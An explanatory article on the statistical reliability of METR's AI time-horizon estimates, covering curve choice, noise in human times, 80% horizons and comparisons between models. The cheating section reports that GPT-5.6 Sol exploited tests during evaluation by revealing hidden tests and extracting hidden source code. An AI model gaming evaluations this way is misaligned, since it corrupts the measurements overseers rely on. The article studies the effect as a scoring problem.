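METR has also tried tasks that are hard for reasons other than length. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Tasks like these produce the failures that a saturated suite lacks. But a failure caused by poor judgment is weak evidence about how long a task the model could handle, so adding such tasks to the fit could lower a horizon without making it easier to interpret.

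### Narrowing the interval without longer tasks

The upper bounds are loose partly because each model's slope is fitted separately, so a redraw can produce an unusually flat curve. If all models instead share one slope, the results of weaker models, whose successes and failures the suite covers well, help determine the slope for strong ones. In the earlier example, with the slope held at 0.6, a 15-point error at 12 hours could raise the horizon to at most 34 hours, instead of 70.

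Some evidence suggests that a shared slope describes the data better. Nguyen and Fithian compared the two approaches on tasks they had left out of the fit, and the shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. But it assumes that success rates fall with task length at the same rate for the strongest models as for weaker ones. This is hard to check because the suite has so few tasks beyond the strongest models' horizons. If a new model does have a flatter curve, a shared slope would give an interval that is too narrow.

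A more drastic option is to stop measuring ability in hours. Alongside the horizons, Kinniment and colleagues present a separate capability index, the MCI, with its own statistical method. Another such index is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which Nguyen and Fithian describe as a major alternative to time horizons. It estimates test difficulty and model ability together from the pattern of results, without converting either into human time. It can therefore combine many different benchmarks without requiring anyone to time tasks that take as long as ten weeks.

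But a score on such an index has no everyday meaning, whereas "tasks that take a person 12 hours" does. An index also doesn't solve the problem of saturation. If a model passes every task in the pool, the results set a lower limit on its score but no upper limit until someone finds a task it fails.

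## Which errors does the printed interval leave out?

Every redraw in METR's bootstrap uses the same type of curve, the same human times and results from the same test runs, so the interval leaves out errors in these. For Claude Opus 4.6, most single changes to the curve or the human times lower the 50% horizon from 12 hours to between 7 and 11. How METR scores cheating can matter far more. One OpenAI model's horizon is either 11 hours or more than 270, depending on the scoring.

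### The choice of curve

In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry refitted the TH1.1 results with eleven alternatives to the standard logistic curve. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail very short tasks, but real models occasionally do.

A few such failures can distort the whole fit. A curve with a 9-hour horizon and a slope of 1.2 predicts one failure in about 1,900 attempts at a one-minute task, while a curve with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 predicts one in 53. If a model fails even a couple of one-minute tasks, the steeper curve fits very badly, so the fitted curve ends up shallower and reaches 50% at a longer task length.

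Barry demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. The change improved its results, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. No other model's horizon fell substantially, probably because Opus 4.6 is closest to the end of the suite.

The alternatives reduce the influence of these stray failures in different ways:

- A fixed slope gives every model the same slope, so a few failures by one model can hardly flatten its curve.
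- A reliability ceiling multiplies the predicted success rate by 0.995, which leaves at least a 1-in-200 chance of failure on any task. In one version, Barry also allowed for attempts at the same task tending to have the same result.
- A Weibull curve comes from survival analysis and treats failure like a death that can occur at any point in the task. Its formula is p = e^(−(t/λ)^κ), where λ sets the time scale. If κ is below 1, the risk per minute falls as the task goes on.
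- A Cauchy curve approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly than the logistic.
- Least-squares fitting keeps the logistic or Cauchy curve but penalizes confident wrong predictions less.
- Splines, local regression and rolling averages follow the observed success rates without assuming one formula for the whole range.

For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable methods. Most other models' horizons varied less. Across recent models, the alternative methods lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

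Barry then tested how well each curve predicted results it was not fitted to. He left one task family out of one model's results, refitted the curve, predicted the model's success on the missing tasks, and repeated this for every family and model. The fixed slope had the lowest error on both of his measures, but the Weibull curve, local regression and most of the logistic versions had only slightly higher errors. He also tried moving each model's slope part of the way toward the average, and the predictions improved as he moved it closer.

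Figures in Barry's note imply that the fixed-slope fit puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30% below METR's estimate. The lower figure isn't necessarily right. Most of the tasks in the test are far shorter than 12 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours, so a curve could predict them well and still be wrong about the task length at which a strong model's success rate falls to 50%.

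### The regularization mistake

Until March 3, 2026, METR's code did not find the best-fitting curve. For each model it maximized

C × (fit to the data) − β²

with C set to 10. The β² term is a regularization penalty. Statisticians use such penalties to keep a fit from following noise, but this one pulled every slope toward zero, which Barry says had no good justification.

The penalty made all the curves slightly too shallow, which raised the estimated horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Most of the data on a strong model comes from tasks shorter than its horizon, where it usually succeeds. A flatter curve through those high success rates reaches 50% at a longer task length. Most of the data on a weak model comes from tasks longer than its horizon, and flattening the curve there moves the 50% point to shorter tasks.

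METR fixed the mistake by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%.

The corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, well inside its old interval of 6 to 98 hours. But the bootstrap ran the same faulty code on every redraw, so it did not reveal the error. METR publishes its code and data, so outsiders can look for other similar mistakes.

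### Errors in the human times

Barry estimated how imprecise the human times are by comparing different people's times on the same task. About 80% of single successful attempts fall within a factor of three of the true time. He also compared expert estimates with later timings of successful attempts at the same tasks, and found that about 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. If an expert estimates that a task takes 16 hours, the true time could easily be 4 hours or 64.

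Timing more people shrinks the factor of three, to about 1.65 with four successful attempts. But METR has timed people on few of the longest tasks, so the horizons of the strongest models depend mainly on the rougher expert estimates.

These errors also tend to push the strongest models' horizons up. Some tasks rank among the longest only because someone overestimated their length, so a model that completes a supposed 20-hour task may have done only 8 hours' worth of work. Random errors also mix easier and harder tasks at each estimated length, which flattens the success curve.

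Barry tried two ways to measure the effect. He first lowered every human time above eight hours to eight, which reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Some of these horizons stayed above eight hours, so gross overestimates of human times on the longest tasks can't explain most of the horizons' length.

The second method, called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), starts by making the data worse. Barry added random errors to the human times, refitted the curve, and did this 200 times at each of several noise levels. He then described the average effect with the formula

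horizon with added noise / reported horizon = e^(bλ)

Here λ is the added noise as a multiple of the noise already in the data, and b measures how strongly the horizon responds. The real data have λ = 0. Data with perfect human times would have λ = −1, so the corrected horizon is the reported one times e^(−b). For Opus 4.6 this gives 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the reported horizon. The correction changes the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5 very little.

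The table shows the correction for four curves fitted to Opus 4.6's results. The "as fitted" figures in the last three rows are worked back from the percentage changes in Barry's note.

| Curve | 50% horizon as fitted | Corrected for noise | Corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Reliability ceiling | about 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
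| Weibull | about 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |
| Fixed slope | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |

The correction narrows the gap between the highest and lowest figures from more than three and a half hours to about an hour. The fixed-slope figure moves by only 6%, probably because noise raises the other horizons mainly by flattening the curve, and a shared slope limits that flattening.

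The agreement makes a figure below 12 hours more believable, but SIMEX extrapolates to a noise level that nobody can observe. When Barry added as much noise as the data already contain, Opus 4.6's horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled. Overall, he guesses that the strongest models' 50% horizons should be cut by about 30% to correct for inflation from noise, but he can't rule out any cut from 0 to 60%.

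A systematic error, which shifts all the human times in the same direction, would affect the horizon estimates more than random errors would. When ErnestScribbler treated the human times as uncertain, the intervals widened by only 14%, because random errors partly cancel. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The success curve depends only on the ratio of a task's human time to the horizon, so if every human time is 2.3 times too long, the horizon is too. An error of that size would put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 5 or 28 hours instead of 12 and shift its whole interval by the same factor.

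METR's choice of people to time could cause errors of this kind. Thomas Kwa, in a 2026 METR note on the method's limitations, says that top engineers, such as those at AI labs, would be faster than the people METR timed. Nathan Witkin, in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR relied on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its peers. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that stronger people tended to get the harder tasks. If so, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, which could also affect the doubling time. Testing this would require data from METR.

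METR also leaves out failed human attempts. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 4 hours and a third gives up after 8. METR would take the geometric mean of only the two successful times, which is 2.8 hours. If the third person would have needed at least 8 hours, the geometric mean of all three times would be at least 4 hours. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Kwa says METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so the right adjustment may be smaller.

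This error pushes the horizon in the opposite direction from the noise. Multiplying the SIMEX correction by the increase for failed attempts would put Opus 4.6 at 6 to 18% below METR's 12 hours. This is only a rough guide, because the two adjustments overlap: both change the human times. Using an ordinary mean instead of a geometric one would also change them, raising the average human time by about 25%, according to Kwa.

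### Where longer tasks are hardly harder

Even with perfect human times, METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this with

log-odds of success = α − βf(log₂ t)

where α is a model's ability, and the slope β and the function f are the same for all 26 models. In METR's fit, f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which can bend but never falls as tasks get longer. It is this curve that turned out to be nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes.

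Their second fit uses item-response theory, a method developed for exams that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together. Each task's difficulty is the value of f for its human time, plus one adjustment for its family and another for the task itself. If most models fail a particular one-hour task, the fit can therefore give it a higher difficulty than is usual for one-hour tasks. To get the success curve, Nguyen and Fithian average over the range of difficulties they expect at each human time.

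In the flat region, a small change in the success rate can change the horizon a lot. Suppose a model succeeds on 52% of 2-minute tasks and 48% of 30-minute tasks. Its 50% horizon is somewhere between 2 and 30 minutes, but a shift of two percentage points in the success rates would move it to one end or the other. A straight line has to slope through this region, so it gives a much more definite crossing point than the data support.

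For six models that METR puts at between 2 and 15 minutes, the spline and item-response fits gave 50% horizons substantially different from METR's, some of them outside METR's 95% intervals. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 is also in this range. It was the only model whose estimate fell outside its old interval when METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1, perhaps partly because of the flat region.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their two fits by predicting results on task families they had left out. Both fits beat the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from models in the 2-to-15-minute range, and for most individual models the evidence is too weak to settle which fit is better. For the strongest models, the three fits are almost the same.

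METR's published horizons may still rank the older models well, even if they are wrong about the length of task those models complete half the time. When Nguyen and Fithian converted their ability scores to the same scale, the results nearly matched METR's horizons, and were closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizon estimates were.

### Test conditions

Every redraw uses attempts that METR ran under one set of conditions. If those conditions helped or hurt a model, every redraw has the same bias.

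A model may have seen some tasks during training, which could explain why Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40% when the public tasks are removed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and Barry's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench tasks behind most of the drop. Opus 4.6 also does particularly well on other optimization problems like those in RE-Bench. Barry therefore attributes the drop to the large influence of a few tasks, which the interval does cover.

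The choice of agent software, or scaffold, seems to matter less. METR tests scaffolds on a small separate set of tasks before running the full suite. According to a comment on the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR tested Codex and Claude Code, the agent programs from OpenAI and Anthropic, and found no significant difference from its own scaffolds. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate rose 34% after METR changed its testing software, so the rest of the setup can affect the estimate.

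The computing resources available during a test can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compared well-resourced and poorly resourced setups on a coding benchmark and found that scores differed by more than the few percentage points that often separate the top models. With a slope like Opus 4.6's, an error of five percentage points near the horizon changes the estimate by a factor of 1.4.

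A larger effect can come from the token budget, which limits how much text a model can process and write during an attempt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that tasks that take humans longer also require more compute from a model, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens in cybersecurity tests increased the 80% horizon of the strongest models from roughly 2 hours to 14. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

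METR checks whether each model had enough tokens, so the effect on its own horizons is probably smaller. A tight token budget has the advantage of keeping a suite from saturating. In an earlier analysis, AISI noted that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates on its cyber tasks were too high to calculate a horizon. Only six of those tasks took eight hours or more, so the 14-hour figure is very rough.

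Cheating has produced the largest differences so far. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it detected more exploitation of the tests than in any public model it had run with the same kind of scaffold. The model sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in one case extracted hidden source code with information about the expected answer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives three results:

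- 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours, if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard rule
- 71 hours if METR drops those attempts from the data
- more than 270 hours if they count as successes

The standard rule counts attempts where the model cheated as failures, which gives too low a horizon if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting these attempts as successes gives too high a horizon if the model couldn't have solved all of the tasks honestly. Dropping them assumes the model would have done as well on them as on its other attempts at tasks of similar length, and leaves less data on the tasks where it cheated.

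Both alternatives are outside the printed interval because every redraw uses the standard scoring rule. According to The Decoder, METR doesn't believe GPT-5.6 Sol is far ahead of other leading models, so the 270-hour figure is better evidence that the measurement broke down than that the model has extraordinary ability. When a model cheats often, readers need to know the scoring rule as well as the interval.

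### Do the alternatives stay inside the interval?

Barry concludes that most reasonable changes to the analysis lower recent models' 50% horizons but leave them inside the printed intervals. He still thinks the largest source of uncertainty is the choice of tasks, which the intervals do cover.

For Opus 4.6, this is only partly reassuring. Cotra's interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, is so wide that the estimate could fall by half and still be inside it. Most of Barry's changes also lower the estimate, and their effects add up. With the noise correction and private tasks only, the reliability ceiling and Weibull curves give 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 13 minutes, just below the lower end of the interval. Each of those estimates would have its own interval, which would reach lower still. Counting failed human attempts would offset some of the decrease, but little in these checks supports the upper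 half of Cotra's interval.

Barry's conclusion also applies only to tasks like METR's. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a task is novel or has limited resources, and found that models did much worse on the messier tasks. According to METR's web page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, performance also drops substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

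Developers can also train models directly on any kind of task that software can score. Kwa says this makes it hard to build a suite of such tasks that doesn't overestimate performance on real work. The horizon for Opus 4.6 could therefore overstate what it can do in everyday software work, even if METR had the right curve, perfect human times and thousands of tasks.

The intervals don't currently include the difference between METR's tasks and ordinary work, and nobody has a reliable figure for its size. The more open-ended tasks in TH2 address part of this problem. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move toward more creative evaluations but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

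## How far can the 80% horizon be trusted?

METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. METR calculates both from the same fitted curve, so any mistake in the curve affects both, even though the 80% horizon looks more cautious. Most of the known mistakes make the 80% horizon too short, by about half in the worst cases, but one critic argues that it is ten times too long.

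### One curve gives both horizons

Under TH1 and TH1.1, METR calculates the 80% horizon from the fitted curve's two parameters, the 50% horizon h and the slope β. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, says the 50% and 80% horizons are not fully independent estimates, because a two-parameter curve can't fit its top and bottom separately. As a result, a model can do better on long tasks but get a lower 80% horizon.

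For example, suppose a suite has equal numbers of 1-hour, 4-hour and 16-hour tasks, and a model passes 80%, 50% and 20% of them. The curve fits these rates exactly, with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour. A new version of the model then passes 40% of the 16-hour tasks and does as well as before on the rest. Its 50% horizon rises to 6.5 hours, but its 80% horizon falls to 42 minutes, because the better results at 16 hours flatten the curve and so lower the success rate it predicts on short tasks.

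Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve, but says the suite has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. He also says the 80% horizon was "kind of an afterthought/robustness check".

The gap between the two horizons has grown as models have improved. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 in the table below come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), which reported them when GPT-5 came out.

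| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1 | 59 min | about 15 min | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| o3 | TH1 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 | TH1 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | about 12 h | about 70 min | 10 | 0.6 |

Alexander Barry's tests for METR suggest that the fitting method at least partly explains why stronger models' success rates appear to fall more gradually with task length, though some of the difference may be real. In those tests, a single slope for all models gave the best predictions. With a single slope, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is about 5 for every model.

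One advantage of the 80% horizon for strong models is that it falls where the suite has plenty of tasks. In the earlier example based on Opus 4.6, changing the success rate at 12 hours by 15 points either way gave 50% horizons from 5.8 to 70 hours. The same change gives 80% horizons from only about 68 to 80 minutes, as long as the success rate at one hour stays at 82%. The 80% horizon is much more sensitive to the one-hour rate. It would be 42 minutes if that rate were 77%, and just under 2 hours if the rate were 87%.

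### Failures on very easy tasks

A few failures on very short tasks can distort METR's curve because the fitting method heavily penalizes failures on tasks where the curve predicts almost certain success. The penalty for each failure is −log(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of success. This penalty is 6.9 when p is 99.9%, ten times as large as when p is 50%. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Barry notes that even a 90% success rate on tasks where the curve predicts 99.9% can flatten the fit substantially.

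When Barry counted all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours, while its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. These figures imply that the slope of the fitted curve rose from 0.6 to about 0.95. The old and new curves cross at roughly five and a half hours, where both predict about 62% success. The steeper curve predicts more success on tasks shorter than that and less on longer ones, so the 80% horizon rises and the 50% horizon falls.

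Opus 4.6 did fail some of those easy tasks, so the 2-hour figure is not a better estimate. But a few failures on tasks that take several minutes shouldn't halve the estimate of the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

According to Barry's note for METR, the penalty term that METR removed in March 2026 generally lowered the 80% horizons of all models, and affected earlier models' 80% horizons more than their 50% horizons. The 80% estimates published before the correction are therefore slightly too short.

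Barry's alternative curves as much as double the 80% horizons of some recent models, but the methods that predicted unseen results well give more similar estimates, as the table shows for Opus 4.6. The "as fitted" figures were back-calculated from Barry's percentage changes.

| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 80% horizon as fitted | Corrected for noise | Corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic | about 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min | 1 h 1 min |
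| Reliability ceiling | about 1 h 17 min | 1 h 25 min | 1 h 11 min |
| Weibull | about 1 h 8 min | 1 h 14 min | 1 h 7 min |
| Fixed slope | about 1 h 36 min | 1 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min |
| Local regression | about 1 h 7 min | 1 h 23 min | 1 h 7 min |

### Errors in the human times

The noise correction in the table adjusts for errors in the human times. These errors lower the 80% horizon even if overestimates and underestimates are equally likely. On a curve like the one for Opus 4.6, the success rate at one hour is 82%. If half of the tasks listed at one hour really take 15 minutes and the other half really take 4 hours, the model passes 91% of the first half and 66% of the second, for an average of about 79%. The underestimated tasks lower the average by more than the overestimated ones raise it, because the success rate on short tasks is already close to 100%.

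If every human time in the suite were wrong by a factor of four, half of them in each direction, the observed 80% horizon would be 51 minutes instead of 71. The 50% horizon would stay at 12 hours, because around 50% the gains and losses cancel. (Noise does raise the 50% horizon of the strongest models, but that is because the suite runs out of longer tasks.)

Barry guesses that 80% horizons should rise by roughly 20% to correct for noise, though he finds it hard to rule out anything from 0 to 50%. His correction for Opus 4.6 and METR's own curve is only 9%.

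The choice of tasks can matter more than this. Removing the public tasks changes 80% horizons more than 50% horizons for most models, and many recent models do somewhat worse without them. Barry's figures imply that the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from about 70 minutes to 51 minutes on private tasks alone, before any correction for noise.

All of these corrections apply to TH1.1. Kinniment and colleagues ran separate robustness checks for TH2, which has different tasks, so Barry's finding on the older suite is not a reason to add 20% to a TH2 figure.

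### A typical task or a random one?

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) argued that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long. Moss's fit gave an 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with METR's 15 minutes, and about 6 minutes for the best models of early 2026.

The argument depends on what "80% success on one-hour tasks" means. Under Moss's "typical" definition, the model has an 80% chance of succeeding on a one-hour task of average difficulty for its length. Under the "marginal" definition, it has an 80% chance of succeeding on a one-hour task picked at random. Moss prefers the marginal definition because a user with a one-hour job doesn't know whether it is unusually hard for a model.

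An example shows why the two differ. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing a 4-hour task of average difficulty for its length, and its odds of success quadruple each time the task length halves. It then has an 80% chance on an average 2-hour task. But suppose only a third of 2-hour tasks are average. Another third are as easy as average 24-minute tasks, and the rest are as hard as average 10-hour tasks.

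| 2-hour tasks | As hard as an average task of | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Easy third | 24 min | 99% |
| Average third | 2 h | 80% |
| Hard third | 10 h | 14% |

On a random 2-hour task, the model's chance of success is 64%. Its success rate on the easy tasks can be at most 20 points above 80%, but its rate on the hard ones is 66 points below. If tasks of every length vary in the same way, the chance of success on a random task is 80% at 53 minutes. The 80% horizon is therefore 2 hours by the typical definition and 53 minutes by the marginal one. The 50% horizon is 4 hours by both.

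The gap grows with the variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length, and Moss estimates that this variation is large. By that estimate, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for models as an average task 4.7 times as long.

Moss originally wrote that METR's method roughly follows the typical definition. In the comments, METR staff replied that it is closer to the marginal one. METR fits its curve to all attempts at all tasks, without calculating the average difficulty of tasks of a given length, so the hard tasks already pull down the success rates and flatten the slope. In the example above, a curve fitted to the average success rates between one and four hours would have a slope of about 0.9, compared with 2 for tasks of average difficulty. Its 80% horizon would be 51 minutes, close to the correct marginal figure of 53.

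Moss accepted that calling METR's method "typical" was wrong, but doubted that a method could give the marginal horizon without explicitly averaging over difficulty. The estimates still differ widely. For the model that a METR commenter took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's fit gave a horizon of about 110 minutes under the typical definition and 5 minutes under the marginal one, while METR's figure was 42 minutes.

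A statistician who works with METR had built a similar fit, also using the marginal definition. It gave recent models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, although it tended to give longer 50% horizons too. The statistician suspected that Moss's fit treats errors in the human times as variation in difficulty. If an expert estimates one hour for a task that takes four, the task looks like an unusually hard one-hour task. The METR fit handled tasks with estimated times separately. Moss agreed that modelling the human times would probably narrow the gap between the horizons the two definitions give, but thought there was too little public data to settle the matter.

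Nguyen and Fithian provide a useful check because their item-response fit does average explicitly over difficulty. They also scored 80% horizons directly on task families left out of the fit. They subtracted 0.8 points for each failure on a task shorter than the predicted horizon and 0.2 for each success on a longer task, so the expected score is best when the predicted horizon is where the success rate crosses 80%. Scores at a single success level are noisy, so they averaged scores over levels from 75% to 85%.

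Nguyen and Fithian's item-response fit also beat the shared-slope logistic curve at the 80% level, but the two curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. If explicit averaging over difficulty cut the 80% horizon by a factor of ten, the item-response curve should have been far lower. Nguyen and Fithian also treat the human times as exact, so errors in those times may not fully explain Moss's low figures. The results may also differ because Nguyen and Fithian let the variation in difficulty change with task length, whereas Moss uses one value for all lengths.

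Moss's definition is therefore the right one for someone deciding whether to hand over a task, but the tenfold correction is probably much too large.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

Many jobs need a success rate well above 80%, and METR's formula gives a horizon for any level. At 99%, the horizon is h(1/99)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. For Opus 4.6, that is about 20 seconds. With the steeper curve from Barry's easy-task experiment, it is about 4 minutes, more than ten times as long. METR publishes neither figure because they depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

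Kwa says METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths to measure a 99% horizon without relying on that shape. Simple arithmetic gives a similar number, since a model with a true success rate of 99% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 unrelated tasks in a row (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). With fewer tasks, even a perfect score would leave a fair chance that the true rate is below 99%. Covering lengths from one minute to 16 hours in five bands, each spanning a factor of four, would take 1,500 tasks, more than six times as many as TH1.1 has.

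The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken or unfairly scored, even a perfect model would pass only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero. Kwa says the share of faulty tasks must be far below 1%. The same faults would hardly affect the 50% horizon.

Task diversity is just as important, because the failures that matter at this level are rare. A suite of 300 similar tasks might contain none of the kind that the model would fail in real use. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time reliably.

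People may not exceed 99% reliability by much either. Barry based his reliability ceiling on research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons because those two have very similar trends, but both trends come from the same fitted curves.

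## When do overlapping intervals still show that one model is ahead?

On TH1.1, Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes and o3 has one of 2 hours 1 minute. Their 95% intervals overlap, since the one for Opus 4.5 starts at 2 hours 50 minutes and the one for o3 ends at 3 hours 21 minutes. The gap between the two estimates is still statistically significant at the 5% level, even if their errors are unrelated. This means that two equally able models would show a gap this large less than 5% of the time.

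The opposite mistake is to treat a higher point estimate as proof of a lead. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the March 2023 version's on TH1, but only 3% longer on TH1.1. A single model's estimate can also change, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's did when it rose by 34% after METR changed its testing software. *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for comparing language models, notes that in evaluations generally, one model's results from two tests can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

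### How far apart must two horizons be?

Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences*, note that data analysts often check whether two intervals overlap, and compare this check with the standard significance test. Corotto, in *Comparative Confidence Intervals*, calls the overlap rule an "overlap myth" and says it does not hold for any conventional type of error bar.

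The rule fails because it adds the two margins of error together. This would make sense only if one estimate were too high by its full margin whenever the other was too low by its full margin, which rarely happens by chance. The standard test uses the variance of the difference:

variance of the difference = s1² + s2² − 2ρ·s1·s2

Here s1 and s2 are the standard errors of the two horizons on a logarithmic scale, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

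Suppose two models' 95% intervals each run from half the estimate to twice the estimate. The intervals overlap until one horizon is four times the other. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so each estimate has a standard error of 0.35 on the logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.50, and the gap is significant once it exceeds 0.98, which is a factor of 2.7. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.35, and a factor of 2.0 is enough.

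When two intervals both extend a factor of k either way, the ratio of horizons needed for significance is k^√(2(1 − ρ)). For k = 2:

| Correlation between errors | Ratio needed |
|---|---|
| −1 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.55 |
| 0.9 | 1.36 |
| 0.97 | 1.19 |

The first row shows the overlap rule, which is exact only if every error that raises one model's horizon lowers the other's by the same factor.

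*Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives a rule of thumb for comparing two independent 95% intervals on a chart. The p-value for the difference is about 0.01 if the intervals just touch, and about 0.05 if they overlap by about half the length of one arm (the distance from an estimate to the end of its interval). On METR's chart, this means measuring the arms on the logarithmic axis.

### Testing real pairs of models

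METR's intervals are often lopsided, so it matters which arms go into the calculation. A lead disappears if METR overestimated the leading model or underestimated the other one. The relevant arms are therefore the lower arm of the leader's interval and the upper arm of the other model's. Let a and b be their lengths on the logarithmic scale. The lead is significant, approximately, if

log(ratio of horizons) > √(a² + b² − 2ρab)

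The table applies this to five pairs of models with overlapping intervals. The last column shows how strongly the errors must be correlated for the lead to be significant. The figures are TH1.1 estimates from before the March 2026 correction.

| Leader and other model | Ratio of horizons | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and o3 | 2.6 | none |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 and o3 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
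| Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| o3 and Opus 4 | 1.2 | 0.94 |

Opus 4.6 leads Opus 4.5 by slightly more than Opus 4.5 leads o3, but the evidence for Opus 4.6's lead is weaker because both intervals are wider.

Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, says correlated performance makes the error bars for comparisons between models "a bit smaller". If he means smaller than the error bars for a single model, the correlation is a bit above 0.5, because at 0.5 the interval for the ratio of two models' time horizons is as wide as the interval for one model. At a correlation of 0.7, the first three leads in the table would be significant and the last two would not.

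Kwa also says it makes little sense to care whether a model is just behind the previous best, 10% above it or 20% above it. The arithmetic supports him, because with intervals that extend a factor of two either way, a 20% lead is significant only if the correlation between the two estimates is at least about 0.97, and a 10% lead only if it is at least about 0.99.

Two models may still differ when neither has a statistically significant lead. At a correlation of 0.7, METR's data would be consistent with o3's horizon being anywhere from 0.8 to 1.8 times that of Opus 4.

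### Why models share errors, but not all of them

Two models' errors are correlated mainly because the models attempt the same tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that this correlation arises whenever the same questions tend to be easy or hard for both models, and expects this to be true even of unrelated models.

Both models' horizons are also estimated from the same human times. A systematic error in those times, like the one ErnestScribbler tested, would change both horizons by the same factor and leave their ratio unchanged, so a comparison between two models on the same suite doesn't need to allow for it.

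Random errors in the human times, by contrast, affect the strongest models' estimates most. With the noise correction in Alexander Barry's note for METR, Opus 4.6's time horizon would be about four times o3's instead of about six times.

Models also differ in what they are good at. Of the 34 tasks in TH1.1 whose details are public, Opus 4.5 passed every attempt at all but six. Barry compared the two Opus models on those six:

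| Public task | Source | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for a chat model | RE-Bench | 0% | 100% |
| Rust coding contests | RE-Bench | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling law | RE-Bench | 25% | 86% |
| Embedding repair | RE-Bench | 50% | 100% |
| Symbolic regression, level 2 | HCAST | 0% | 83% |
| "Which does worse" | HCAST | 0% | 0% |

If a redraw of the tasks includes several copies of the four RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon rises, while Opus 4.5's is more likely to fall because it failed most of its attempts at them. These tasks therefore tend to shift the two estimates in opposite directions. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops to about 7 hours. If Opus 4.5's stays at about 5 hours, Opus 4.6's horizon is about 1.4 times as long, down from roughly 2.4 times.

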